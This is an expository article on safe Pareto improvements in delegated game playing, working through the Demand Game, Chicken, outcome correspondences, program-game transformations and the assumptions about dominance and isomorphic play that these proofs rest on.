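# The definition of safe Pareto improvements and the games that admit them

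## A game left to representatives whose play cannot be predicted

In game theory, a Pareto improvement is a move from one outcome to another that makes nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game, or to its players' instructions, that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been without it. This holds however the original game would have gone, not just on average. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) developed the idea for people who hand a strategic decision to a human or software representative and cannot predict what the representative will do.

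### The Demand Game

The main example concerns two invented countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, and the desert between them. Neither country wanted the desert until geologists found oil there. Each must now decide whether to claim it and whether to raise an army, which gives four possible actions. DM ("Demand with Military") means invading the desert to annex it. RM ("Refrain with Military") means letting the other country have the desert while building defences against an attack on one's own territory. DL ("Demand with Leader") means raising no army and sending only the country's leader to make the claim. RL means neither claiming the desert nor arming.

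Oesterheld and Conitzer assign the following payoffs to the sixteen combinations. Aliceland chooses the row and Bobbesia the column, and Aliceland's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | RM | DM | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **RL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both countries invade the desert, they fight a devastating war, worth −3 to each. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 conference version has −5 there, but the argument is the same. A country that arms while its neighbour does not can invade the neighbour, which accounts for the payoffs of 5 and −5. The four cells at the bottom right, where nobody has an army, have the same payoffs as the four at the top left, except that when two unarmed leaders make rival claims, no war follows and each country gets 1.

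A table like this describes a normal-form game, which consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility for each player under every combination of actions. A utility is a number for how much the player values the result. The players choose at the same time. Each combination of actions is an outcome, and an outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player and at least as good for all the others. War is not Pareto-optimal, since both countries would be better off at (RM, RM).

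One action strictly dominates another if it gives its player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Against Bobbesia's four actions in turn, DM earns Aliceland 2, −3, 5 and 5, while DL earns −5, −5, 2 and 1, so DM strictly dominates DL. RM also strictly dominates DL, and both armed actions strictly dominate RL, so a country that plays well will arm.

Sometimes dominance takes more than one round to do its work. In a contract negotiation that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, use as an example, Alice is a lawyer who gains from putting loopholes into the fine print whatever Bob does. Bob gains from insisting on a simple contract only if there are loopholes to guard against. Complicated contracts are therefore not strictly dominated at the start, but they become so once Bob has ruled out a contract without loopholes. The game that remains when no further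 round removes anything is the reduced game, and the order of removal makes no difference to it. In the Demand Game a single round is enough:

| | RM | DM |
|---|---|---|
| **RM** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DM** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

### Chicken and its equilibria

The reduced game is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. DM corresponds to driving on and RM to swerving. Each player gets 2 for driving on while the other swerves, 1 if both swerve, 0 for swerving alone, and −3 if they crash.

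A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Chicken has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, (DM, RM) and (RM, DM), and a third in which both do. Suppose Bobbesia plays DM with probability 1/4. Aliceland then expects (1/4)(−3) + (3/4)(2) = 3/4 from DM and (1/4)(0) + (3/4)(1) = 3/4 from RM, so it does equally well with either. If Aliceland also plays DM with probability 1/4, the same is true for Bobbesia, so this is the third equilibrium, and war breaks out in it with probability 1/16.

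The definition does not single out one of the three equilibria. If each country plays its part in the equilibrium it prefers, both invade and the result is war, which is not an equilibrium. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, consider it "unsolved and probably unsolvable". In their example, a friend of Alice and Bob can decide whether the two will play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. The kinder choice depends on how they would play Chicken, and the friend has no good way of working that out.

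*Equilibrium Selection and Consistency* (Norde et al., 1996) supports this pessimism by proving that no rule for selecting among equilibria can meet three modest conditions across all finite games. The rule must always give an answer, pick the best action when there is only one player, and keep its recommendation to the remaining players the same when some players are already committed to the choices it recommends. People can still coordinate in a particular game through custom or luck, but the theorem counts against waiting for a general theory of how competent players will act.

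Because the Demand Game is symmetric, both countries have some reason to expect the symmetric equilibrium, with its one-in-four chance of DM. That reason is much weaker in an actual quarrel over territory, where the two sides will differ in strength and in how much they want the land. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that they made the game symmetric only to keep it simple. They accept that some games have a focal equilibrium, one that stands out so clearly that everybody expects it, but maintain that many others do not.

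Predicting how people will play one game is hard, but it may be easier to say when they would play two games alike. The relevant notion is isomorphism. Two games are isomorphic if one turns into the other once somebody relabels the actions and, for each player separately, rescales the payoffs by a positive factor and shifts them by a constant. In symbols, there is a relabelling Φ of each player's actions such that, for every player i and every outcome a,

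u_i(a) = λ_i u'_i(Φ(a)) + c_i, with λ_i > 0,

where u_i is the player's utility in the first game and u'_i the same player's utility in the second. Rescaling and shifting leave every comparison between a player's options as it was, including comparisons between gambles, so isomorphic games have the same dominated actions and the same equilibria up to the relabelling.

One of two isomorphic games can be better for both players. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a pair of Chicken games in which every payoff x in one becomes 2x + 4 in the other (in the formula, λ_i = 1/2 and c_i = −2). The same change turns the reduced Demand Game's payoffs of −3, 0, 1 and 2 into −2, 4, 6 and 8. The players face the same dilemma, but each is better off in all four outcomes.

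### Why the countries may be unable to settle

The obvious remedy is for the two countries to make a binding agreement on an outcome or a lottery over outcomes. This works in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Mutual cooperation gives both 3, mutual defection gives both 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. Defecting strictly dominates, so without an agreement each player will predictably get 2, and a binding agreement to cooperate is clearly better for both.

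For the Demand Game, the natural proposal is to toss a coin for the desert. The toss is worth 1 to each country on average, which is better than war or the 3/4 that each would expect from the random equilibrium, but worse for Aliceland than the 2 it would have had if Bobbesia was going to yield anyway. Whether the toss is an improvement therefore depends on what would have happened without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes several ways in which the players can fail to settle that question.

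The countries may have no forecast of how their representatives will play. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where people can attach odds to the outcomes. A country in that position has no expected payoff to compare with the payoff of 1 on offer.

Each country may instead have a forecast of how the representatives will play, and the two forecasts may conflict. No outcome of the Demand Game has payoffs that add up to more than 2, so no lottery over outcomes can give both countries more than 1. If each is sure the other will back down, each expects 2, and no agreement can give both what they expect. The same problem can arise without certainty. A country that plays DM and thinks the other will play RM with probability q expects 2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3, which is more than 1 when q exceeds 4/5. Two countries that are each 85 per cent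 confident that the other will back down both expect 1.25 from invading. No settlement can give both of them that much, so at least one will reject any proposal, and both will then invade. Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe a similar case in which two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. Each expects a payoff of 5 from sending its navy while the other only issues an announcement, but no joint plan can give both of them more than 3.5.

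Better means of commitment do not prevent this kind of overconfidence. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) imagine two people whose AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting. There are three slots. The first is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 to the first person and 3 to the other, and the third is worth 1 to each. Failing to agree is worth 0 to both. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code before choosing. Each person thinks the other's program will probably demand its owner's favourite slot but give way to a program that never gives way itself. Given that belief, each person's best choice is to submit a program that never gives way, so both do, and the assistants fail to agree on a time.

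Even if the players' honest forecasts are compatible, each player has a reason not to reveal its own. If Aliceland expects 3/4 from the default, it would gain from the coin toss. But if it can persuade Bobbesia that it expects 1.5, any settlement Bobbesia offers will have to give it at least 1.5. Such a claim is also a threat, because a player in Chicken who claims to expect the favourable equilibrium is in effect announcing an intention to drive on. When both countries claim to expect 1.5, the talks fail even though both would have gained from the coin toss.

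The classical theory of commitment offers limited help here. According to its central results, the folk theorems, players who can make binding commitments can reach roughly any feasible combination of payoffs in equilibrium, provided each gets at least what they could secure alone. This leaves many possible settlements, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that choosing one may require the players to agree about the default after all.

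### Handing the decision over

In the story of the Demand Game, each country's parliament appoints a commission to make the choice, one led by Alice and the other by Bob. Aliceland's parliament could order Alice to play DM, but it trusts her judgement more than its own and would rather tell her to "make whatever demands you think are best for our country", perhaps with a reward proportional to how well the country does. The parliaments are the original players, whose welfare counts, and Alice and Bob are their representatives. By default, both parliaments tell their representatives to play the game as well as they can.

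Economists usually study delegation because agents have interests of their own, and much of their principal–agent literature is about limiting an agent's choices or designing payments to keep those interests in check. Oesterheld and Conitzer instead assume that the representatives are competent and want only what their instructions say they should want. This assumption is generous, but it isolates the difficulty that interests them: Alice and Bob can be brilliant and loyal and still end up at war, because no amount of skill guarantees that they will settle on the same equilibrium.

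The instructions are also public and binding, so each commission can see the other parliament's instructions and must follow its own. The parliaments are therefore playing a game when they choose instructions, and one parliament can make its instructions depend on the other's. A commission instructed to play a certain game plays it in the ordinary way, at the same time as its opponent, and cannot make further commitments or appoint a subcommittee.

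Delegation strengthens the case against a settlement based on expected payoffs. To know whether a lottery beats the default, a parliament would have to work out how the commissions are likely to play, and it appointed a commission because it could not or would not do that analysis. The parliaments need a pair of instructions that they can compare with the default without forecasting anything. Can any such pair leave both countries at least as well off as the default would, whatever Alice and Bob would have done by default?

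The Demand Game has a safe Pareto improvement. Each parliament orders its commission, on condition that the other parliament does the same, to choose only between DL and RL, and to treat (DL, DL), where two leaders without armies make rival claims, as if it were war, with a payoff of −3 each. The commissions then face a game isomorphic to the reduced one and should play it in the corresponding way, so wherever they would have gone to war, they play (DL, DL) instead and each country gets 1.

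## The definition of a safe Pareto improvement

Checking that both countries gain from the new instructions means comparing what Alice and Bob do under them with what they would have done by default. Only one of these will happen, so the definition needs notation for how the representatives would play any game, including games that nobody asks them to play.

### The play function

Oesterheld and Conitzer define a play function Π, where Π(G) is the outcome that would result if the representatives played the game G. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Π(G) is mutual defection, because defecting strictly dominates cooperating. In the Demand Game, the parliaments do not know Π(G). Oesterheld and Conitzer treat Π(G) as a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on something unknown.

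The parliaments do not know how Alice and Bob approach games. The possible ways can be put in a list, where each entry specifies an outcome for every game. For example, an entry in which they go to war in the Demand Game also specifies what they do under the new instructions. For most purposes, the parliaments only need to know which entries are possible, not how likely each one is.

The parliaments choose among subset games. Write the original game as G = (A, u), where A is the set of outcomes and u gives each player's utility in each of them. A subset game G' = (A', u') allows each player some or all of the original actions, and its utilities u' can be entirely different from u. In the Demand Game, the new instructions amount to this subset game:

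| | RL | DL |
|---|---|---|
| **RL** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **DL** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from the original table, where (DL, DL) is worth 1 to each country.

### The definition

A subset game G' is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on G if

u(Π(G')) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty,

where the inequality has to hold for every player. "With certainty" means that it holds for every entry on the list, so for every way in which the representatives might play.

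Both sides of the comparison use u, the original players' utility function, even though the utilities u' influence what the representatives do in G'. If we used u' to evaluate the new outcomes, the new instructions would never help anybody, because u' assigns each outcome the same payoffs as the outcome it replaces. Under u, each country gets 4 more from (DL, DL) than from the war it replaces.

Using u' could also make a worthless change look good. Suppose the parliaments left the actions unchanged and told the commissions to add 10 to every payoff. Every number in the table would go up, but the commissions would have no reason to act differently, and neither country would be better off.

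The comparison is possible because a subset game has no outcomes that the original game lacks, so u already assigns a value to each of its outcomes. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer drop the restriction to subset games, and in most of their examples they score each game by the payoffs in its own table. This makes sense when a friend decides what Alice and Bob will play for, since they really get those payoffs. It requires a player's utilities to mean the same thing in every game.

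The definition allows for no change at all, so every game is an SPI on itself. An SPI is strict if, in addition, there is some player i with

u_i(Π(G')) > u_i(Π(G)) with positive probability.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 conference paper and the web text of their journal article misprint this inequality with G' on both sides, which no game could satisfy. In the Demand Game, the SPI is strict if there was some chance of war. If Alice and Bob were certain to avoid war anyway, the new instructions would change their actions but not what either country gets.

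Later papers define strictness without probabilities. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld require only that somebody gain under at least one way of playing that fits their assumptions. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2025 paper has a much stronger requirement, that somebody gain in every possible case. The Demand Game fails this test because when one country would have yielded to the other, both get what they would have got anyway. The pair of Chicken games in which every payoff x becomes 2x + 4 passes, since any payoff above −4 goes up.

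### Why a higher average is not enough

A simpler plan is for both parliaments to order their commissions to play RM. The table below compares this plan with the DL–RL instructions in each of the four cases that could arise by default. The probabilities are those of Chicken's random equilibrium, in which each country plays DM with probability 1/4. The last column assumes that the commissions choose DL where they would have chosen DM, and RL where they would have chosen RM.

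| Default outcome | Probability | Default payoffs | Both ordered to play RM | DL–RL instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RM, RM) | 9/16 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| (RM, DM) | 3/16 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| (DM, RM) | 3/16 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| (DM, DM) | 1/16 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| *Average* | | 3/4, 3/4 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both plans raise each country's average payoff from 3/4 to 1, but only the DL–RL instructions are an SPI. Under the order to play RM, Aliceland gets 1 less than it otherwise would whenever Bobbesia was going to yield, and Bobbesia gets 1 less whenever Aliceland was going to yield.

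The difference matters when the forecast changes. If Aliceland puts the chance of (DM, RM) at nine in ten and the chance of war at one in ten, it expects 1.5 by default and will refuse an order to play RM. With the DL–RL instructions, it expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If the two games match as the last column assumes, these instructions are no worse than the default under any forecast, because they lower none of the payoffs being averaged. Two countries with contradictory forecasts can therefore both accept them.

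The table also shows why the parliaments have to change the payoffs as well as ban armies. If they only banned armies, DL would strictly dominate RL, since it earns 2 instead of 1 against RL and 1 instead of 0 against DL. Both commissions would play DL, and each country would get 1 in every case. The order to play RM gives the same payoffs, so banning armies alone is unsafe for the same reason. Telling the commissions to treat (DL, DL) as if it were war preserves the original dilemma and any advantage either country would have had in it.

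Oesterheld and Conitzer connect the definition to the dominance principle in decision theory. Someone who has several models of how the representatives think, and no idea how likely each model is, can still prefer G' to G if G' does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. This standard is strict enough that a plan would not be an SPI if it left Aliceland slightly worse off in one unlikely case and saved it from war in all the others.

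The guarantee covers uncertainty about how the representatives play, but not other kinds of luck. DiGiovanni and colleagues give the example of two parties who would by default fight over some territory. The parties instead tell their representatives to accept a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. The side that loses the lottery might have won the war, so the lottery is safe only if one values the war by its expected result rather than by who would have won.

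To tell whether a change is safe, the parliaments need to know which outcome of the new game goes with which outcome of the old one. It is not enough for the two games to give the same payoffs with the same probabilities. Suppose the commissions swapped roles under the new instructions, so that each country took the desert exactly when it would otherwise have yielded. In the symmetric equilibrium, each country would get 0 and 2 as often as before. But the change would not be safe, because whenever a country would have got 2, it would now get 0.

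### Outcome correspondence

An outcome correspondence is a claim of exactly this sort. Let Φ be a rule that assigns to each outcome a of G a set Φ(a) of outcomes of G'. Oesterheld and Conitzer write

G ∼Φ G' if Π(G') ∈ Φ(Π(G)) with certainty.

If the representatives would have reached a in G, then in G' they reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a). If Φ(a) contains several outcomes, the claim doesn't specify which one they reach. If Φ(a) is empty, a cannot happen in G. The claim is about these particular representatives, so it may not be true of a different pair.

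The argument for the Demand Game uses two such claims. The first links the full game G to its reduced game R through Φ, which maps each of the four outcomes in which both countries arm to itself and the other twelve to the empty set. The second links R to the DL–RL game G' through a rule Ψ that replaces DM with DL and RM with RL.

To get from G to G' one has to combine these claims, and Oesterheld and Conitzer prove a set of rules for doing so.

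| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | G ∼id G, where id(a) = {a} | A game's outcome matches itself. |
| Inverse | If G ∼Φ G', then G' ∼Φ⁻¹ G, where Φ⁻¹(a') is the set of all a with a' ∈ Φ(a) | A correspondence also works backwards. |
| Composition | If G ∼Φ G' and G' ∼Ψ G'', then G ∼Ψ∘Φ G'' | Two correspondences in a row make one. |
| Weakening | If G ∼Φ G' and Φ(a) ⊆ Ξ(a) for every a, then G ∼Ξ G' | A claim stays true if it becomes less precise. |
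| The uninformative correspondence | G ∼all G', where all(a) = A' | Whatever happens in G, something happens in G'. |
| Exclusion in the old game | If G ∼Φ G' and Φ(a) is empty, then Π(G) ≠ a | An outcome of G with no counterpart never occurs. |
| Exclusion in the new game | If G ∼Φ G' and Φ⁻¹(a') is empty, then Π(G') ≠ a' | An outcome of G' that matches nothing in G never occurs. |

Composition holds because Π(G') lies in Φ(Π(G)) and Π(G'') lies in Ψ(Π(G')), so Π(G'') lies in Ψ(Φ(Π(G))). For exclusion, suppose that Φ(a) is empty and the representatives would reach a in G. Their outcome in G' would then have to belong to the empty set, which is impossible. Applying the same argument to the inverse of Φ proves the version for the new game.

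In 2025 Oesterheld and Conitzer added a rule to their original set. If two correspondences Φ and Ξ both hold between G and G', then so does their intersection, which assigns to each outcome a of G the outcomes that are in both Φ(a) and Ξ(a). For example, if Φ(a) contains only b and c, and Ξ(a) contains only c and d, then outcome a in G implies outcome c in G'.

In the Demand Game, composition links G directly to G'. War at (DM, DM) maps to (DL, DL), and the other three armed outcomes map to their unarmed counterparts, which gives the last column of the table above. When the new game also has dominated actions, one can reduce both games, match the reduced games, and then use the inverse rule to go from the reduced version of the new game back to the full one.

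### From correspondences to improvements

A correspondence Φ is Pareto-improving if u(a') ≥ u(a) for every outcome a of G and every a' in Φ(a). This holds trivially for any a where Φ(a) is empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that G' is an SPI on G exactly when there is a Pareto-improving Φ with G ∼Φ G'.

Suppose there is such a Φ. By the definition of a correspondence, Π(G') is certain to be in Φ(Π(G)). Every outcome in that set is at least as good for every player as Π(G), so u(Π(G')) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty, and G' is an SPI.

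For the converse, suppose G' is an SPI on G. Define

Φ(a) = {a' ∈ A' : u(a') ≥ u(a)},

so that Φ(a) collects all the outcomes of G' that are at least as good for everybody as a. This Φ is Pareto-improving by construction. It remains to check that G ∼Φ G'. Take any a and a' that could occur together as Π(G) and Π(G'). Because G' is an SPI, u(a') ≥ u(a), so a' is in Φ(a), as required. (The original proof of this half starts with the inequality the wrong way round, but the rest of it makes the intention clear.)

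The theorem cannot be used to find an outcome correspondence, because the Φ in its converse only restates that G' is an SPI. Without assumptions about the representatives, the rules provide little more than the identity, which links a game to itself, and the uninformative correspondence. The latter is Pareto-improving only if every outcome of G' is at least as good for every player as every outcome of G. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a trivial case in which this holds, where the original game has one outcome that is best for all players and the new game allows only that outcome. Any less obvious SPI depends on some reason to think that the representatives would play two games alike.

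The theorem also doesn't establish whether an SPI is strict, because a correspondence can rule out combinations of outcomes but cannot show that a given combination ever occurs. Proving strictness also requires knowing that some combination in which a player gains is possible.

The proof works for any two uncertain outcomes, so Π(G') need not come from playing a game, and the original players could give other kinds of instruction. For instance, if several subset games were SPIs on G, the players could tell their representatives to jointly pick one of them at random. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt, however, that there are many useful correspondences between a game and instructions of a very different kind.

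The Prisoner's Dilemma is the simplest full example. Call it G, and let G' be the subset game in which both representatives can only cooperate. Competent representatives do not play strictly dominated actions, so there is a correspondence from G to the game in which both can only defect. It keeps (Defect, Defect) and assigns the empty set to the other three outcomes. The uninformative correspondence then leads from the defection-only game to G', and it is precise enough, because G' has only one outcome. Composing the two gives

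(Defect, Defect) ↦ {(Cooperate, Cooperate)}, and the empty set for everything else.

Both players go from 2 to 3, so G' is a strict SPI. This argument depends on excluding other outcomes. If the representatives might have ended up at (Defect, Cooperate), the first player would sometimes have had 4 and would now get 3, so G' would not be safe. The representatives have no choice to make in G', so the utilities that the players assign there make no difference. This example therefore needs no claim about isomorphic games, whereas the Demand Game does.

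### Building the assumptions into the definition

Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, whether G' is an SPI depends on Π, and the assumptions about Π are stated separately from the definition. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld omit Π and include the assumptions in the definition.

They start from a reduction function, Red, which removes irrational actions from a game. It has to satisfy two conditions. Reducing a game a second time must change nothing, and an isomorphism between two games must still be an isomorphism between their reduced versions, so that relabelling or rescaling cannot affect which actions disappear. Unless they state otherwise, Red removes strictly dominated actions until none remain. They then define two kinds of improvement:

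- G' is an isomorphism SPI on G if Red(G') is isomorphic to Red(G), every player gets at least as much in each outcome of Red(G') as in the matching outcome of Red(G), and some player gets more in at least one.
- G' is a simple SPI on G if every outcome of Red(G') is at least as good for everybody as every outcome of Red(G), with a strict gain for at least one pair of outcomes.

Replacing mutual defection with mutual cooperation is a simple SPI. These two conditions are motivated by a result in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume there that representatives ignore strictly dominated actions and play isomorphic games isomorphically, and they prove that an SPI under these assumptions must satisfy one of two conditions of this form. The later paper takes that result as its starting point.

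Anyone can check the conditions from two payoff tables, without random variables or correspondences. One can also easily substitute a different Red, such as one that also removes any action dominated by a random mixture of other actions.

However, the word "safe" now depends on assumptions that the definition no longer states. Suppose Alice is bolder when she sends leaders than when she sends armies. Then she does not play isomorphic games alike, and an isomorphism SPI could leave one of the countries worse off. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition, it would not be an SPI for these representatives. Conversely, the parliaments might know something particular about Alice and Bob that makes some other change safe, but the newer definition would not count that change as an SPI.

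The newer definition also needs care when players delegate. Sauerberg and Oesterheld usually give each player a single utility function across all games, which is natural when the players play the new game themselves. In the DL–RL game, which is played by delegates, each side needs two utility functions. The commissions' utilities determine whether the game is isomorphic to the reduced Demand Game, and the countries' utilities determine whether it is an improvement.

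### Transforming strategies instead of games

DiGiovanni and colleagues leave the game as it is and change the players' strategies. Let p = (p_1, p_2) be a pair of programs that can read each other's code, and U_i(p) be player i's payoff from it. A transformation f replaces each program with a new one, so that f(p) = (f_1(p_1), f_2(p_2)). The transformation is an SPI if U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every pair p, and some player does strictly better for at least one pair.

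In their meeting example, two stubborn assistants fail to agree on a slot. Suppose each owner adds code to the original program. If the other program contains the same addition, the new program works out what the two originals would have done against each other. If they would have agreed on a slot, it chooses that slot. If they would have chosen different slots, it chooses the third slot, so each owner gets 1 instead of 0. The new program does what the original would have done against any program without the addition.

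This does not assume that the assistants play similar games alike, because the new programs compute the default outcome and then improve on it. It also works for every pair of original programs, including badly written ones. But the default has to be available for inspection. Alice and Bob would have to show what they would have done in the Demand Game, which people cannot easily prove about themselves. The DL–RL instructions, by contrast, do not require anyone to find out whether there would have been a war.

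The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes both approaches in the same terms in a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. An SPI is a transformation f such that, for every p in some set P, everyone is at least as well off under f(p) as under p. For DiGiovanni and colleagues, p is any pair of programs. For Oesterheld and Conitzer, p consists of the true game G and any play function Π that fits their assumptions, and f replaces G with G' but leaves Π unchanged.

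Both definitions hold p fixed in the comparison. Neither rules out that a player who knows conflict will be less harmful might choose a more aggressive p. The Center on Long-Term Risk sees this as a reason for others to refuse to take part unless they can be sure that taking part will not lead to higher demands.

A further limitation, which the agenda credits to Oesterheld, concerns strategies outside P. Aliceland has options besides the default and the DL–RL instructions. For example, it could order Alice to play DM whatever Bobbesia does. The DL–RL instructions are better than the default, but this does not prove that they are better than ordering Alice to play DM, so Aliceland needs a further reason to prefer them. The agenda suggests looking for transformations that are SPIs on any set of programs, as DiGiovanni and colleagues try to do. "Always play DM" would then be one of the programs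 that f can improve, and if both countries used f, neither would do worse than with their original programs.

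## Two assumptions about how similar games are played

To prove that a change is safe, the parliaments must assume something about how their commissions' play in one game relates to their play in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two such assumptions. The first is that representatives never play a strictly dominated action, and that removing such an action from a game doesn't change how they play it. The second is that they play two isomorphic games alike if neither game has strictly dominated actions. Neither assumption picks out an equilibrium, and both are compatible with war in the Demand Game.

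### Removing dominated actions

Let b be an action of player i in the game G, suppose that another of player i's actions strictly dominates b, and write G − b for the game without it. Assumption 1 is that

G ∼Φ G − b, where Φ(a) is empty if player i plays b in a, and Φ(a) = {a} otherwise.

Under this assumption, player i's representative never plays b, and every representative does the same thing in G − b as in G. The second claim is stronger. Suppose Alice feels surer of DM when it beats two of her other actions than when it beats none, so she invades more readily in the full Demand Game than in the reduced one. She never plays a dominated action, but she still violates the assumption because the presence of DL and RL affects her choice between DM and RM.

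Composition allows the parliaments to apply the assumption repeatedly, but each further round requires a little more of the representatives. In the contract negotiation, complicated contracts become a bad choice for Bob only because he can count on Alice to put in loopholes, so he has to be competent himself and trust that she is too. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that game theorists have rarely questioned this kind of reasoning. They add that anyone who believes in Nash equilibrium already accepts part of it, since no equilibrium uses an action that repeated strict dominance removes.

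The order of removal makes no difference because removing one strictly dominated action never rescues another. Suppose b′ strictly dominates b, and somebody removes some other strictly dominated action first. If that action is not b′, then b′ is still available and still beats b against everything that remains. If it is b′, then a third action b″ strictly dominates b′, and so

u_i(b″, ·) > u_i(b′, ·) > u_i(b, ·)

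whatever the other players do, which means that b″ strictly dominates b. Every dominated action therefore has to go sooner or later, and every order of removal ends in the same reduced game.

### Why weak dominance will not do

One action weakly dominates another if it is never worse for its player and sometimes better. Game theorists often remove weakly dominated actions too, and a version of Assumption 1 for weak dominance would reduce many more games. Unfortunately, it would also be inconsistent, as this game shows:

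| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

M weakly dominates both T and B. If we remove T first, R weakly dominates L, because both give the column player 1 against M and R does better against B. Without L, the row player prefers M to B, and only (M, R) is left. If we remove B first, L weakly dominates R, because L does better against T. Without R, the row player prefers M to T, and only (M, L) is left.

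With a weak-dominance version of Assumption 1, the first order of removal would prove that the representatives are certain to play (M, R) in the original game, and the second that they are certain to play (M, L). Together, these conclusions leave no possible outcome, yet the representatives must play something. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the same argument for any game that two orders of removal reduce to different outcomes. In this example, the column player is indifferent between L and R as long as the row player is sure to choose M. The choice between them depends on whether the row player is more likely to play T or B by mistake, and choosing an order of removal implicitly assumes an answer.

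### Mixtures and duplicates

Other extensions are harmless, such as also removing actions that are dominated by a mixture of other actions. Suppose one action earns 4 against L and 0 against R, a second earns 0 against L and 4 against R, and a third earns 1 against both. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but tossing a coin to choose between them earns 2 on average whatever the opponent does. The order of removal also doesn't matter for dominance by mixtures, so Oesterheld and Conitzer could have based their first assumption on it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld try both versions on random games and find that improvements are more common when mixtures are allowed.

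Duplicate actions cause a different problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine a Demand Game in which Aliceland has an extra action, DM′, which could be a second invasion route. It gives both countries the same payoffs as DM when Bobbesia is armed and slightly different ones when Bobbesia is not. Once DL and RL are eliminated for both countries, DM and DM′ are identical, so neither strictly dominates the other and Aliceland keeps three actions in the reduced game. But Aliceland has only two unarmed actions, so the unarmed part of the table is too small to contain a copy of the reduced game. The two assumptions then yield no improvement beyond the trivial one, although the dispute over the desert is the same as before.

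The obvious repair is to assume that one can delete DM′ and count any play of it as a play of DM. This restores the usual improvement, but it is a different kind of assumption from Assumption 1, which maps each outcome either to itself or to nothing. The new assumption maps two outcomes of the old game to the same outcome of the new one. Alice may well have played DM′ in the original game, so we can't claim that she never plays it.

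Marx and Swinkels studied a restricted form of weak dominance called nice weak dominance. It allows a player's weakly dominated action to be removed only if, whenever that player is indifferent between it and the action that dominates it, every other player is too. In the table above, this rule would prevent the removal of T because, against R, the row player gets 2 from both T and M, but the column player gets 0 from one and 1 from the other. Different orders of removal can still leave different games under this rule, but the games are strategically equivalent. An assumption based on nice weak dominance would therefore also have to leave open whether the representatives ever play the actions it removes.

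### When the table is not the whole game

Strict dominance is a good guide only if the table contains everything that depends on the players' choices. Repeated play is a familiar case where the table for a single round doesn't. Suppose two people play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one, and each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 4 at once and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ) in all. Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more, even though defecting strictly dominates it in the single-round table.

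Further commitments have a similar effect. If Alice could bind herself, after receiving her instructions, to leave the army at home as long as Bob did the same, an unarmed action might be sensible for her, and it would no longer follow that both countries arm by default. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have the representatives play once, at the same time, with no power to commit or to delegate again. One can instead write the whole repeated interaction as a single large game, with one action for each long-run plan, and apply Assumption 1 to that. But always defecting does not strictly dominate every other plan in the larger game, so the simple argument for mutual defection no longer works. The restriction to a single round is substantial for neighbouring countries, which deal with each other year after year.

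### Playing isomorphic games alike

Assumption 2 is that if G and G′ are isomorphic and neither contains a strictly dominated action, then G ∼Φ G′ for some isomorphism Φ between them.

The argument for this assumption is that players in isomorphic games face the same problem under different names. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that each player should also carry over its beliefs about the others, so a player who expects the other side to back down in one game should expect it in the second. Harsanyi and Selten built a similar requirement into their theory of how to select an equilibrium, but here it is used to avoid having to select one.

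The word "some" is needed because of games like Rock–Paper–Scissors. Replacing Rock with Paper, Paper with Scissors and Scissors with Rock for both players gives Rock–Paper–Scissors again, with every win still a win and every tie still a tie. This rotation is therefore an isomorphism from the game to itself. If the representatives' play had to respect every isomorphism, then whenever they played Rock they would also have to play Paper in the same game. The weaker assumption avoids this contradiction because leaving all the names unchanged is also an isomorphism, and their play can respect that one.

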